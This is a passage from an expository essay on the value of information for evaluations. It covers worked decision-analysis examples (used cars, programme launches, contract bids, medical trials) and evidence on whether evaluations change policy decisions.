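Larson and Berliner illustrate the calculation with a woman buying a used car. Every car on the lot costs $4,000. A third of them are bad and will need $2,000 of repairs, but she cannot tell which. An inspector charges $200 per car, catches 90% of bad cars (the inspection's sensitivity), and passes 80% of good ones. She has cars inspected one at a time and buys the first that passes.

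Buying blind costs $4,000 plus a one-in-three chance of a $2,000 repair bill, or $4,667 on average. Hiring the inspector has an unknown average cost, K. Since a rejected car sends her back to where she started, $200 poorer, K appears on both sides of the equation:

K = 1/3 × [0.9 × (K + 200) + 0.1 × 6,200] + 2/3 × [0.2 × (K + 200) + 0.8 × 4,200]

The solution is a little over $4,470, so the inspector saves her about $196. Of every 30 cars, ten are bad, and the inspector passes one of them. The other 20 are good, and the inspector passes 16. Since 17 cars in 30 pass, she pays for about 1.76 inspections on average, which comes to $353. One in 17 of the cars that pass is bad, which adds an average of $118 for repairs.

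At the highest fee the buyer should accept, buying with inspections costs the same on average as buying without them, so rejecting a car is equivalent to swapping it for one that nobody has examined. Swapping a bad car saves $2,000 in repairs but brings an average repair bill of $667, for a gain of $1,333. Swapping a good car loses $667. A perfect inspector would find a bad car in one inspection out of three, so each inspection would be worth a third of $1,333, or $444. The actual inspector rejects a bad car in 30% of inspections, which is worth $400 per inspection, and a good car in about 13%, which costs $89. The highest fee the buyer should accept is therefore $311 per inspection.

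The March 1983 draft of Larson and Berliner's paper gives $455 and $318 instead. Their equation yields $444 and $311, so the draft's figures are probably arithmetic errors. The differences don't affect the argument.

For any share of bad cars p, repair cost R, sensitivity s and pass rate for good cars t, the highest fee is:

p × (1 − p) × R × (s + t − 1)

An inspector who tosses a coin passes half the cars of each kind, which makes the last bracket zero. Larson and Berliner remark that imperfect information is better than none if it is not "too imperfect", and the formula gives the limit. A $200 inspection is worth its price only if s and t add up to more than 1.45, and for the inspector in the example they add up to 1.7.

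The buyer may still be unlucky. If the inspector rejects three cars and then passes a bad one, the buyer will have spent $6,800, far more than the average cost of buying without an inspection. This happens to about one buyer in 370. Larson and Berliner still count her choice as correct, given what she knew when she made it.

She also knew the inspector's error rates, which in the story she gets free from an "Independent Association of Evaluators of Evaluators". Larson and Berliner point out that it can be rational to pay for such information. Suppose half of the inspectors in town are as good as this one and the other half pass cars at random. An inspection by an unknown inspector is then worth only about $156, so if it costs $200, she should buy the car without one. With a reliable reference, she would learn half the time that she had found a good inspector, and in that case she would save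 $196, so she should pay up to $98 for the reference.

The value of information also depends on what the chooser can do with it. In an earlier problem from 1962, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard considers a buyer named Joe who can pay $1,000 for a used car that usually sells for $1,100. There is an 80% chance that it needs $40 of repairs, which would leave him $60 ahead, and a 20% chance that it needs $200, which would leave him $100 behind. Buying it gains him $28 on average. If he could learn the repair bill before deciding, he would refuse the car when the bill was $200, and his average gain would rise to $48, so perfect information is worth $20.

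The dealer then offers a $60 guarantee that covers half of a small repair bill and all of a large one. Given what Joe knows, the guarantee is a poor buy, because it reduces his average gain to $24. But if he knew the car was bad, the guarantee would turn his $100 loss into a $40 gain. The offer alone therefore raises the value of perfect information from $20 to $28.

It has a larger effect on the value of an imperfect test. For $9, a mechanic will check the steering, which is faulty in 10% of the better cars and 60% of the bad ones. If the mechanic finds a fault, the chance that the car is bad rises to 60%, but Joe can still buy it with the guarantee and expect to gain $32. With that option, the test is worth $13.60. If Joe couldn't buy the guarantee, he could only turn down a car with faulty steering, and the test would be worth $7.20, less than the mechanic charges. Similarly, the Hawaiian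 officials had to either keep or scrap their three-teacher scheme. If they could have chosen a cheaper version, evidence about which parts of the scheme worked would probably have been worth more to them.

Tests of the same question also reduce each other's value. Before the steering test, perfect information was worth $28 to Joe. Afterwards it is worth $14.40 on average, because the test has already provided the other $13.60.

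### Launching a programme

Larson and Berliner apply the same method to an agency that is considering a new programme. Launching it costs C. If it works, society gains a benefit B, which is larger than C. If it has no effect, society gains nothing. The agency gives probability P0 to no effect and P1 = 1 − P0 to success. For a fee F, an evaluator will report whether the programme is likely to work. The evaluator wrongly reports an effect with probability α when there is none, and misses a real effect with probability β. The agency launches only after a favourable report. This is the car problem, except that the agency cannot go back for another programme.

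Launching without an evaluation has an expected net cost of C − P1B. Evaluating first has an expected net cost of F + P0αC + P1(1 − β)(C − B), because the agency always pays the fee, sometimes launches a useless programme and sometimes launches a good one. The highest acceptable fee makes these two costs equal:

F = P0(1 − α)C − P1β(B − C)

The first term is the money the agency saves by not launching useless programmes. The second is the net benefit it loses by turning down programmes that would have worked.

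This formula compares the evaluation with launching, so it gives the right answer only when launching is the agency's best default action. It also commits the agency to obeying the report. Suppose the programme costs $1 million and brings a benefit of $3 million if it works, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Launching has a positive expected value whenever the chance of success is above one third. In millions of dollars, three different priors give:

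| P0 | Best default | Fee from the formula | True value of the evaluation | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Launch | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Do not launch | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Launch | −0.265 | 0 | 0.1 |

The formula is correct at P0 = 0.5 but not at P0 = 0.8. At 0.8, launching loses $400,000 on average, so a sensible agency would not launch the programme without an evaluation. The formula wrongly counts avoiding that loss as part of the evaluation's value. The evaluation adds value by finding some programmes worth launching, which brings in $320,000, less $40,000 wasted on false alarms. The table shows the error, because it values the evaluation at 0.68 and perfect information at 0.4, and no imperfect evaluation can be worth more than perfect information.

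At P0 = 0.1, the agency is already 90% sure of success. After an unfavourable report the chance of success is still about 65%, well above one third, so the agency should launch anyway. The evaluation is therefore worth nothing, because neither a favourable nor an unfavourable report should change the decision. The negative fee is what the agency would lose by following the report blindly.

To avoid both errors, the agency can calculate the expected net benefit of three policies: always launching (P1B − C), never launching (zero), and launching only after a favourable report (P1(1 − β)(B − C) − P0αC). The value of the evaluation is the highest of these three net benefits minus the higher of the first two, which need no evaluator. With these numbers, the value peaks at $500,000 when P0 is two thirds, where the agency has no preference between launching and not launching.

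The calculation also helps decide how strict a test should be. Larson and Berliner think that much of the criticism of conventional tests fits into this framework, including the complaint that some designs favour a finding of no effect. In the sample-size formula for the training scheme, the number of people depends on the sum of the terms for the two kinds of error. The agency could therefore swap the error rates without studying anyone extra, accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm in return for only a 5% chance of missing a real effect. At P0 = 0.5, the swap raises the evaluation's value from $275,000 to $350,000, because missing a good programme costs twice as much as launching a useless one. At P0 = 0.8, useless programmes are so common that the swap lowers the value from $280,000 to $220,000, so the agency would do better to keep the 5% limit on false alarms.

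### What the method demands

Calculating the value of a real evaluation requires a prior, money values for the possible results, and the evaluator's error rates. The prior may be the least troublesome of the three. For the training scheme, the report is worth $300,000 to a council with a prior of 50%, $100,000 to one with a prior of 70%, and nothing to one with a prior of 80% or more. If the report costs $21,000, it is worth buying for any prior between about 22% and 78%. Councillors who disagree about the scheme can therefore agree to evaluate it if their priors all fall in that range.

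Money values are harder because they include judgements about whose gains count and how much. The council has so far treated a dollar of trainees' earnings as equal to a dollar of its own spending. If it counted each dollar that an unemployed person gains as worth $1.50, a working scheme would bring a net gain of $2 million instead of $1 million. The value of the same report would then fall from $200,000 to $80,000, because wrongly closing a working scheme would be a bigger loss.

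Expected value also treats a 50% chance of losing $1 million as offset by a 50% chance of gaining it. That is reasonable for a city with hundreds of programmes, but a small charity might not survive the loss. When a decision-maker dislikes risk, analysts measure the value of information either by the highest price the decision-maker would pay for it or by the increase in the decision-maker's expected utility, where utility is a scale on which each extra dollar counts for less. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that these measures can rank information differently when separate departments report them to the same headquarters. In its example, one department can take or refuse an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Another chooses between a certain $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. At some levels of risk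 aversion, information about the second department's gamble is worth the higher price, but information about the first's brings the larger increase in utility. The paper advises against using utility gains for such comparisons.

Of the three requirements, error rates may be the easiest to get wrong. The sample-size formula covers errors due to chance, but not the bias from comparing trainees with less motivated applicants, which would make a useless scheme look effective. At the council's prior of 60%, evaluators who are right 70% of the time are worth $100,000, while those who are right 60% of the time are worth nothing. If the council believes that its evaluators are right 80% of the time when they are no better than a coin toss, following their reports will cost it $100,000 on average, plus the fee. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it concerns what a chooser expects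 according to their own probabilities, and here those are mistaken.

Larson and Berliner mention further complications in real evaluations. There are often more than two possible truths about a programme, an evaluator may offer several designs at different prices, and a finding may lead to a better version of the programme, which then needs its own decision. They define an evaluation's "prior information value" as the improvement in policy it is expected to bring, minus its cost, and they would like evaluators to estimate this in advance. But they concede that the estimate is too difficult in all but the simplest situations, and they say their decision trees belong more to "conceptualization" than to implementation. They still recommend the method for thinking about whether to evaluate and which design to choose.

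They are perhaps too cautious about cases like the council's, where a rough range for the prior is enough to justify a $21,000 study. Their caution makes more sense when the evaluation's price is close to its estimated value, because a small change in any input could then change whether the evaluation is worth its price.

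## What should an evaluation measure?

The council could spend its $60,000 on things other than an earnings comparison, such as tracking attendance, surveying employers or checking the provider's costs. The method for calculating what a whole study is worth also works for each of these measurements. "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper by Howard that Howard and Matheson reprint, shows how, using the example of a company's bid for a contract.

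### Bidding for a contract

The company does not know what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. It thinks its cost, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. It treats the two as independent. If the company bids below every rival, it wins the contract and earns its bid minus its cost. Otherwise it earns nothing.

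A bid of b wins with probability (2 − b)/2, and the average cost is ½, so the expected profit is:

(b − ½) × (2 − b)/2

This is highest when b is midway between ½ and 2, at 1¼. The expected profit is then 9/32, or 27/96.

Now suppose the company learns its cost, p, before it bids. Its best bid is midway between p and 2, and its expected profit is (2 − p)²/8. Averaged over all possible costs, that comes to 28/96. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 1/96, or about $10,000.

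If the company instead learns the lowest rival bid, it should bid just below it when the rival bid is above the company's average cost of ½, and otherwise not bid. The rival bid is above ½ three-quarters of the time, and in those cases the company earns ¾ on average. Its expected profit is ¾ × ¾, or 54/96, so knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, about $281,000.

A company that knows both its cost and its rival's bid will bid just below the rival whenever the rival's bid is above that cost. At cost p, it expects to earn (2 − p)²/4, twice what it would expect knowing only its cost. Its average profit is 56/96, and knowing both figures is worth 29/96.

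The rival bid has only twice the range of the cost, yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains that knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins, while knowing the cost does not. The company's best uninformed bid of 1¼ is also higher than any possible cost, so it is already safe from a loss. Knowing the cost only lets it adjust its bid between 1 and 1½. Howard concludes that the company should not hire cost accountants unless they charge much less than 1/96.

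The ranking depends on the choice the company faces. If a customer offers it the contract at a take-it-or-leave-it price of ½, knowing the rival bid is no longer worth anything. Knowing the cost is worth 12/96, because the company can refuse the work whenever it would cost more than ½.

The two facts are also worth slightly more together (29/96) than separately (1/96 + 27/96 = 28/96). A company that knows only the rival bid will sometimes win work at a loss and sometimes pass up work it could have done cheaply. Knowing its cost as well would prevent both mistakes, so learning the cost is worth 2/96 once the company knows the rival bid, instead of 1/96. Measurements of different things can make each other more valuable in this way, whereas in Howard's used-car problem, the steering test made further information less valuable because both were about the condition of the same car.

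### From the decision to the measurement

For the training scheme, the same reasoning gives a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the decision and its date. For the council, this is the signing of next year's contract.
2. List the options and the default action. The council can renew (its default) or close.
3. Find the decision threshold, the value of the measured quantity at which the best action changes. The scheme costs $1 million for 500 trainees, so it breaks even if it raises earnings by $2,000 per trainee.
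4. Ask which uncertain quantities could carry the choice across the threshold.
5. Work out what it would be worth to know each of them.
6. Enlarge the study until one more observation would cost more than it adds.

So far, the scheme has either worked fully or done nothing, but real effects can be any size. Suppose the council's best estimate is a gain of $2,400 per trainee, with a standard deviation of $2,000, which is close to the average and spread of the earlier example. The true gain then has about a two-in-three chance of being between $400 and $4,400. The threshold is well inside that range, so evidence about earnings could easily change the decision. Knowing the gain exactly would be worth about $307,000.

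Other quantities fail at step 4. If the provider charged 5% more than it quoted, the threshold would rise to $2,100, still below the council's estimate of $2,400. The council would renew either way, so the final price is not worth investigating by itself. A survey of trainees' satisfaction is useful to the council only if a bad result would lower its estimate of the earnings gain by at least $400.

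Checking quantities one at a time can miss some that matter in combination. Suppose a scheme returns either $2 million or $1.2 million and costs either $0.8 million or $1.4 million, with even odds on each. A council that learned only that the return was low would still expect to gain $100,000 by renewing, and one that learned only that the cost was high would expect to gain $200,000. Neither fact alone would change the decision, so learning only one is worth nothing. But a quarter of the time the return is low and the cost is high, and a council that knew both would avoid a loss of $200,000, so learning both is worth $50,000 on average.

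For step 6, the council needs the value of studies of different sizes. With n people in each group, and earnings that vary between people by $20,000 as before, the value is:

500 × [s × φ(400/s) − 400 × (1 − Φ(400/s))], where s = 2,000 × √(n/(n + 200))

Here s is how far, in dollars, the study will typically move the council's estimate, and 400 is the distance from the estimate to the threshold. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Tracing one person in each group costs $150.

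| People in each group | Cost | Value of the study | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $7,500 | $96,000 | $88,500 |
| 140 | $21,000 | $168,000 | $147,000 |
| 250 | $37,500 | $208,000 | $170,500 |
| 366 | $54,900 | $231,000 | $176,000 |
| 500 | $75,000 | $247,000 | $172,000 |

The best size is about 366 people in each group, but anything from 250 to 500 comes within $6,000 of the best result. Going from 250 to 366 would use $17,400 that could pay for class visits. If those visits would be worth more than the $22,700 that the extra tracing adds, the council should stop at 250.

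A larger sample also doesn't reduce the bias from comparing trainees with less motivated applicants. Suppose the council subtracts its best guess at this bias, but the guess is typically $2,000 too high or too low. The comparison would then be worth only $193,000, even with an unlimited number of people. If the council allocated places by lottery, a study with 250 people in each group would be worth $208,000.

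### Choosing measurements for medical trials

Health economists make these calculations for trials of treatments. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. British analysts often value a QALY at £20,000, which lets them combine health gains and costs in a single figure, the net benefit.

Analysts rank the uncertain quantities in a model by calculating the value of *partial* perfect information for each one. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this as the most that further research on one quantity could be expected to add. An analyst draws a possible value for the quantity, finds the treatment with the highest expected net benefit if that value were true, and repeats this many times. The analyst then averages those net benefits, subtracts the expected net benefit of the treatment that looks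 best today, and multiplies the difference by the number of future patients. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, the result depends on how uncertain the quantity is, how strongly it affects net benefit, and how uncertain the decision is.

Williams, Ker and colleagues (2022), in *A cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis to inform future research*, applied this to a planned trial of tranexamic acid, a cheap drug that reduces bleeding, for people over 70 with mild head injuries. They put the chance that the drug was worth its cost at 86%. Perfect information was worth only £37 per patient, but that came to £22.4 million across the United Kingdom over 20 years. When they valued information about each set of quantities on its own, only the drug's effect on deaths and how well patients recovered were worth learning more about. Learning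 more about length of hospital stay, the need for brain surgery or side effects was worth nothing.

Those zeros depend on the model's assumption that the drug had no effect on how long patients stayed in hospital. Williams and colleagues also calculated that cutting the average stay by 0.02 days, about half an hour, would by itself justify giving the drug. If the trial's designers relied on the zero and did not record length of stay, they could miss an effect large enough to justify giving the drug.

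A more recent analysis goes on to the value of sample information, and so to the size of the trial. About 6% of patients in British general practice have a record of penicillin allergy, and the record is often wrong. Doctors then prescribe other antibiotics that may work less well. Yang, Bestwick and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, used 811 participants from a trial that had stopped recruiting early because of COVID-19. Over five years, they estimated, offering allergy tests would save £83 and add 0.036 QALYs per patient, for an average net benefit of £806. But the probability that testing was better than usual care was only 48%. (The average can still favour testing, because the possible gains were larger than the possible losses.)

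The original trial's main measure was treatment failure, meaning that a patient needed a different antibiotic within 28 days. Recruiting the remaining 1,267 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the intended difference, would cost £2.37 million and take 46 months. The new trial's information would be worth £249 per patient if it recorded only clinical outcomes, and £3,097 if it also recorded costs and quality of life. For the roughly 80,000 patients who would be eligible over ten years, the additional measures would raise the net value from £17.2 million to £241.5 million.

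The best trial size was 840 people, which gave a net value of £241.7 million. So recording the right outcomes multiplied the trial's value by 14, while choosing the best number of participants raised it by less than 0.1%.

The ranking of outcomes is more credible than the totals. Nobody had measured the participants' quality of life after the first year, so Yang and colleagues assumed that it stayed the same for the next four years. When they grouped participants by who had actually taken an allergy test, the average benefit of £806 became a loss of £6,573. They warn that this regrouping may have undone the randomisation, but such a large change also suggests that the quality-of-life data were fragile.

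A bigger trial costs more and may make patients wait longer for the better treatment. Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, estimated that further research on a bladder test would be worth £30 million. They subtracted £1.8 million for the trial and £8.9 million for the delay, leaving about £19 million. The best sample size was 404 women, almost the same as the 410 from a conventional calculation. The two methods need not agree so closely. According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, researchers have typically used the economic calculation to supplement the conventional one.

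### Tests that change treatment

The bladder test gathers information, so we can judge it the way we judge an evaluation. An accurate test doesn't help patients if their doctors would prescribe the same drug whatever the result, just as a report doesn't help the council if it could not change the vote.

*A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a test. A test has "explanatory effectiveness" if its results help predict how much a treatment will benefit different patients. Its "pragmatic effectiveness" is the average outcome when doctors choose treatments using the result, minus the average outcome when they choose without it. A test can have the first property without the second. If a drug helps one group of patients a lot and another a little, a test that tells the groups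 apart helps predict their benefit, but doctors should still give the drug to both.

A medical test changes outcomes only for patients whose treatment it changes. If it changes treatment for 5% of patients and raises their chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, it raises the overall recovery rate by one percentage point. Accuracy still matters, because errors lead to worse treatments, but it isn't enough to calculate the test's benefit.

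Zhang and colleagues' main measure assumes that doctors choose the best treatment given what they know. Doctors who ignore or misread a result will get less from it, so Zhang and colleagues also allow comparisons between other ways of choosing treatment.

Measuring whether a test changes treatment is not enough either. In the pilot trial that Homer and colleagues analysed, the bladder test clearly affected decisions, since 74% of the women assigned to it had surgery, compared with 94% of the others. But the women's quality of life over six months was slightly better on one standard questionnaire and slightly worse on another, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Average costs were £138 lower with the test, which may also have been due to chance. Fewer than half the women returned the questionnaires needed to calculate QALYs, so the trial could not show whether those who avoided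 surgery were better off.

### Statistics for a decision

Researchers usually test whether an effect differs from zero. The council's threshold is $2,000, so a scheme could have a real effect and still not be worth renewing. IDinsight's *Informing specific decisions with data and evidence*, a guide to evaluating development programmes, traces the usual test to an academic audience that wants general knowledge and is sceptical of every result. When an evaluation serves a particular decision-maker, the guide recommends choosing a statistical standard that suits their decision.

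Fischer, Johnson and Stein's (2021) guide gives the example of a minister who will expand a school-feeding programme only if it raises children's height for their age by at least 0.2 standard deviations. A conventional test of whether the effect exceeds 0.2 is very demanding. If the study's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.1, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate above 0.36, so a programme with a true effect of 0.3 would usually fail.

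Their first solution is a "double-barreled" test. The evaluator recommends the programme if she can reject an effect of zero or less at the 5% level and an effect below 0.2 at the looser 20% level. With the same standard error, an estimate above 0.28 is enough. The minister can then be very confident that the programme helps and fairly confident that it helps enough.

The other solution uses the minister's prior. In their example, the minister initially thinks there is a 16% chance that the effect is negative and a 16% chance that it is above 0.2, and will expand the programme if the chance that it is above 0.2 rises past 70%. After a simulated study, there is a 97% chance that the effect is above zero but only a 33% chance that it is above 0.2, so the evaluator should advise against expansion, although a conventional test would probably have counted the programme as a success.

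The minister should base the 70% cutoff on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If F is the loss from expanding a programme that falls short, and M is the loss from rejecting one that would have been good enough, the minister should expand when the probability of success is above F/(F + M). A cutoff of 70% implies that the minister considers a mistaken expansion about 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken rejection.

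For the training scheme, the cost of a mistake grows with the distance between the true gain and $2,000, so the council only needs to compare its updated estimate with that threshold. Suppose it pays for the study with 366 people in each group. Because it started with an estimate of $2,400, it should renew the scheme if the study finds a gain of more than about $1,780. But under the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a gain would not be significantly different from zero unless it was above $2,900. A council that insisted on significance would wrongly close the scheme after any result between those two figures. On average, that rule would cost it about $32,000, more than half the price of the study.

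IDinsight suggests that evaluations designed for a decision can often use smaller samples. That is true if the decision-maker can tolerate more errors, which depends on the stakes. The council's best sample is 366 people in each group, because each extra person costs little compared with the $1 million at stake. This is much larger than the 140 that gave error rates of 20%, and close to the 390 that researchers would want.

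A looser standard also makes it easier for interested parties to get the answer they want. A minister who favours a programme could state an optimistic prior, or an evaluator could choose the 20% level after seeing the data. Fischer and colleagues say evaluators should not take every stated prior at face value, and can instead use one that assumes no earlier knowledge. IDinsight recommends registering the analysis in advance. Evaluators should also publish the estimated effect and its margin of error, so that a city whose training costs $3,000 per person can compare the result with its own threshold.

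### Do organisations measure the wrong things?

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, believes that managers routinely choose the wrong things to measure. By 1999, he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, with 40 to 80 uncertain variables in each. Most of the variables had an information value of zero. The clients had usually never measured the variables with the highest information value, and they spent the most time on those with little or none. In *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’*, Hubbard (2014) calls this pattern the "measurement inversion" and reports that it held in more than 80 analyses, in fields from drug development to military logistics.

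The first part of Hubbard's claim, that most variables are not worth measuring for a given decision, is plausible because few variables could change the decision on their own. Williams and colleagues, who had no connection with Hubbard's firm, found the same in their head-injury model. The evidence for the second part, that organisations put the most effort into the least valuable measurements, is much weaker. All of it comes from Hubbard's own firm, which sells the remedy, and the article includes no data on how much clients spent measuring each variable or how the firm made the comparison. The clients had also sought help with difficult decisions, so they may not be typical organisations.

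The pattern could also appear when managers choose well. Suppose a company spends a year studying its development costs because they are the most important unknown. By the time a consultant arrives, the company knows those costs quite accurately, so measuring them again is worth little. The consultant finds that a heavily measured variable has a low information value and several neglected ones have higher values. To show that the company chose badly, the consultant would need to know what each measurement was worth before anyone made it.

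Some of the neglect is probably a mistake. Managers may prefer figures that are easy to collect, or avoid measurements that might embarrass them. They may also collect a figure for an auditor or for a different decision, which may make it worth having even if it is useless for the investment Hubbard was hired to analyse. A fair test would take a random sample of organisations, calculate the value of each possible measurement before any measuring began, and compare those values with what the organisations then spent on each one.

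## Do evaluations change decisions in practice?

The calculations so far assume that the council acts on what the evaluators find. Evidence is needed to tell whether real decision-makers do so, and a count of the evaluations that changed a decision is not enough. In the example of a hundred cities, only 44 reports lead a council to close its scheme, but every council is right to buy its report. If the councils had begun 75% sure that the scheme works, only 35 would have changed course, and each report would still have been worth $50,000, more than twice its price.

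A better test is whether the decision depends on the finding. Suppose all hundred councils would renew whatever the evaluators said. In 56 cities the report finds an effect, so 56 councils would appear to have taken the advice, although the reports influenced none of them. To detect influence, a researcher has to know what the decision-maker would have done without the report. The researchers who did the early studies of evaluation use could only read the reports or ask people.

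### What the reports recorded

Larson and colleagues found that relatively few of their 200 criminal justice evaluations reported that anyone had used the findings in a decision, and the proportion varied little between agencies. The team could not tell whether officials had ignored the findings or the evaluators had not recorded how they were used. Timing may be part of the reason, since a report cannot describe decisions made after it is printed. The team therefore planned to send questionnaires to the evaluators, programme managers and funders.

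The reports also left out much of what a reader would need to judge whether an evaluation was worth its cost. Only four of the 200 reports (2%) gave the evaluation's total budget, and 31% gave its duration. The reported durations averaged 11 months and ranged from one month to 42.

Evaluations can influence decisions in ways the final report may never mention, as when a manager hears during the study that clients are dropping out and acts at once. The readers could tell in 136 cases whether evaluators and programme staff had exchanged information during the study, and in 49 of those cases (36%) the two groups had done so.

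Officials elsewhere would have struggled even to obtain the reports. Larson and colleagues sought 283 documents and obtained 232, after 358 requests to 68 sources. Twenty were missing from the federal lending library or out of print. The team doubted that community groups would be as persistent as its project secretary, Dorothy Green, who did most of the searching. They also cited articles suggesting that officials give more attention to what they hear than to what they read, and proposed that evaluators present their findings in person before publishing them.

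### Asking the people involved

In the 1970s Patton and a group of students interviewed decision-makers and evaluators about 20 evaluations of federal health programmes. In these interviews, 78% of the decision-makers and 90% of the evaluators said that the evaluation had affected the programme. Most also saw effects beyond the programme, for example on legislation or general thinking. Patton and the students had expected to have trouble finding even one evaluation that had made a difference.

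Carol Weiss, a pioneer of research on evaluation use, concluded in 1972 that evaluations had generally not had much influence on programme decisions, and said in 1987 that little had changed. The answers Patton's team collected seem to contradict her because the team let people define impact for themselves, while she looked for immediate, direct effects. By her standard the two agree fairly well, because none of the 20 evaluations led directly and immediately to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, an administrator ended a pilot programme after a negative evaluation, and gave the evaluation about a third of the weight in that decision. More often, a study confirmed what people close to the programme already believed. One official recalled that they "were already taking actions before the findings".

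The interviewees were mostly satisfied with this modest influence. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the studies were worth their cost, because people who have commissioned or written an evaluation have reason to think well of it. A study that confirmed a plan was worth paying for only if a different finding would have changed the plan. Patton's interviews cannot show how often that was true, partly because none of the interviewees had thought carefully in advance about how to use the findings.

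A later survey by Shea, which Patton summarises, covered 332 Canadian evaluations. In 55% of them, respondents reported that the findings had informed a specific decision, and in 65% that the findings had changed how people understood the programme. Findings were more likely to inform a decision when the evaluators had identified someone who would be responsible for acting on them, and when they had spent more hours with programme staff. Such contact might make evaluations more useful, but evaluators might also get more of an official's time when the official already wants an answer.

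Patton also reproduces an account of an evaluation with an unusually clear effect, written by Laura Leviton, who researches evaluation use. In the late 1970s Paul Hill ran a congressionally mandated study of federal education programmes, which led to many specific changes in the law. Hill had worked on the congressional staff, and he consulted members' offices throughout the study. He avoided subjects on which the parties had hardened their positions and looked for questions on which they could still negotiate. His team also drafted the wording of the amendments. The questions he chose were valuable to study because their answers could still change a vote.

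### Building the decision into the evaluation

In the late 1970s two decision analysts, Snapper and Seaver, tried something similar with formal methods. *The Irrelevance of Evaluation Research for Decision Making* (1980) describes their work on the Community Anti-Crime Program, through which the federal Law Enforcement Assistance Administration paid neighbourhood groups to organise block watches, escorts for elderly people and similar activities. Working with each of eight local projects, they listed the project's objectives, weighted them by importance and combined the results into one score, from 0 for no effect to 100 for the most the project could plausibly achieve.

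One of the eight, the Midwood-Kings Highway Development Corporation in Brooklyn, soon had to decide whether to take in a neighbouring area, as New York was redrawing its service districts. Expansion would add about 50% to the group's territory and population, with no extra money. Its director, Richard Shapiro, was at first quite certain that expansion would harm the project, and was considering it mainly for political reasons.

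Shapiro spent a day with the analysts estimating how well the project would do on each objective, with and without the new area. He estimated that by 1981 the combined score in the original area would reach 98 without expansion and 92 with it. The loss was smaller than he had expected, so he decided to expand. The group expanded and later judged that it had lost some effectiveness but had still performed as well as it expected.

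This is a rare case in which the decision-maker's view is on record both before and after the analysis. But evaluation data did little to change that view. The project's results supplied the starting score of 46, and the later figures were Shapiro's own predictions. The analysis mainly helped him work out what he already believed. It is also a single case, from a project successful enough to be nominated as a national model.

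The analysts had less success with Congress. In the summer of 1979 Congress was considering whether to close the office that ran the programme or give it $10 million, $20 million or $40 million a year for five years. The main evaluation had few results yet, so Snapper and Seaver relied on experts' judgements. The experts scored the programme at 7.5 out of 100 in 1979 and predicted it would reach 16.8, 25.3 or 35.2 by 1984, depending on its funding.

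To compare these scores with costs, the analysts asked what a perfect programme would be worth. The answers ranged from $15 million to $500 million a year, and the analysts used the median, $300 million. At that value, the three levels of funding would bring net gains of about $40 million, $55 million and $65 million in 1984. If Congress instead added up costs and benefits from the beginning, the $20 million option was best through 1984, and the $10 million option was best through 1981.

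Snapper and Seaver stress that none of these calculations favoured closing the office. Closing it would be best only if a perfect programme were worth less than $60 million a year. But the experts' estimates went as low as $15 million, so the conclusion was less secure than it sounds. The analysts discounted the low estimates because they seemed to reflect what Congress would pay rather than what the programme was worth. They checked the $300 million figure by estimating the value of volunteers' time, which came to $323 million a year. Nearly all of that came from assuming that each of 160 block-watch projects would attract volunteer work equal to 200 full-time jobs. The estimate counts the value of the hours people gave, whether or not those hours prevented any crime.

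Snapper and Seaver analysed how much to give one anti-crime office in the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration. By the time they finished, Congress was no longer making that decision, and it ultimately decided to shut down the whole agency. Congressional staff told them that their results were compelling, but that the office was too small to deserve special treatment.

### Experiments with mayors and cities

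When people are asked whether an evaluation influenced them, their answers depend on memory and candour. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) instead reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In the other, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to send such letters.

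The experiment chose at random which mayors heard about the research, so the other municipalities show what would have happened without it. About one informed mayor in ten adopted reminder letters who would not otherwise have done so, which is a substantial effect for so little effort. But reminder letters are cheap and offend few voters, and the mayors were learning that a policy worked. The experiment does not show whether a mayor who learned that a popular programme was useless would close it.

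The mayors sensibly gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. This could mislead them, because if a programme's effect varies a lot from place to place, an excellent trial from abroad may predict the local effect less accurately than a crude comparison done at home.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters and other messages from government. The cities went on to use a tested message in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which messages they adopted.

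The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the communication before the trial. When the trial changed an existing letter, the city adopted the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the trial introduced a new letter. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. An improved version of an annual tax letter goes out the following year with little effort, whereas someone has to find staff and money to keep sending a new one.

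Many of the messages may not have been worth adopting, so the low adoption rate is not necessarily a sign of waste. It is more worrying that stronger evidence made so little difference to adoption. A city planning a trial could make itself more likely to use the result by testing changes to something it already does, or by setting aside money in advance to continue whatever works.

### Why findings go unused

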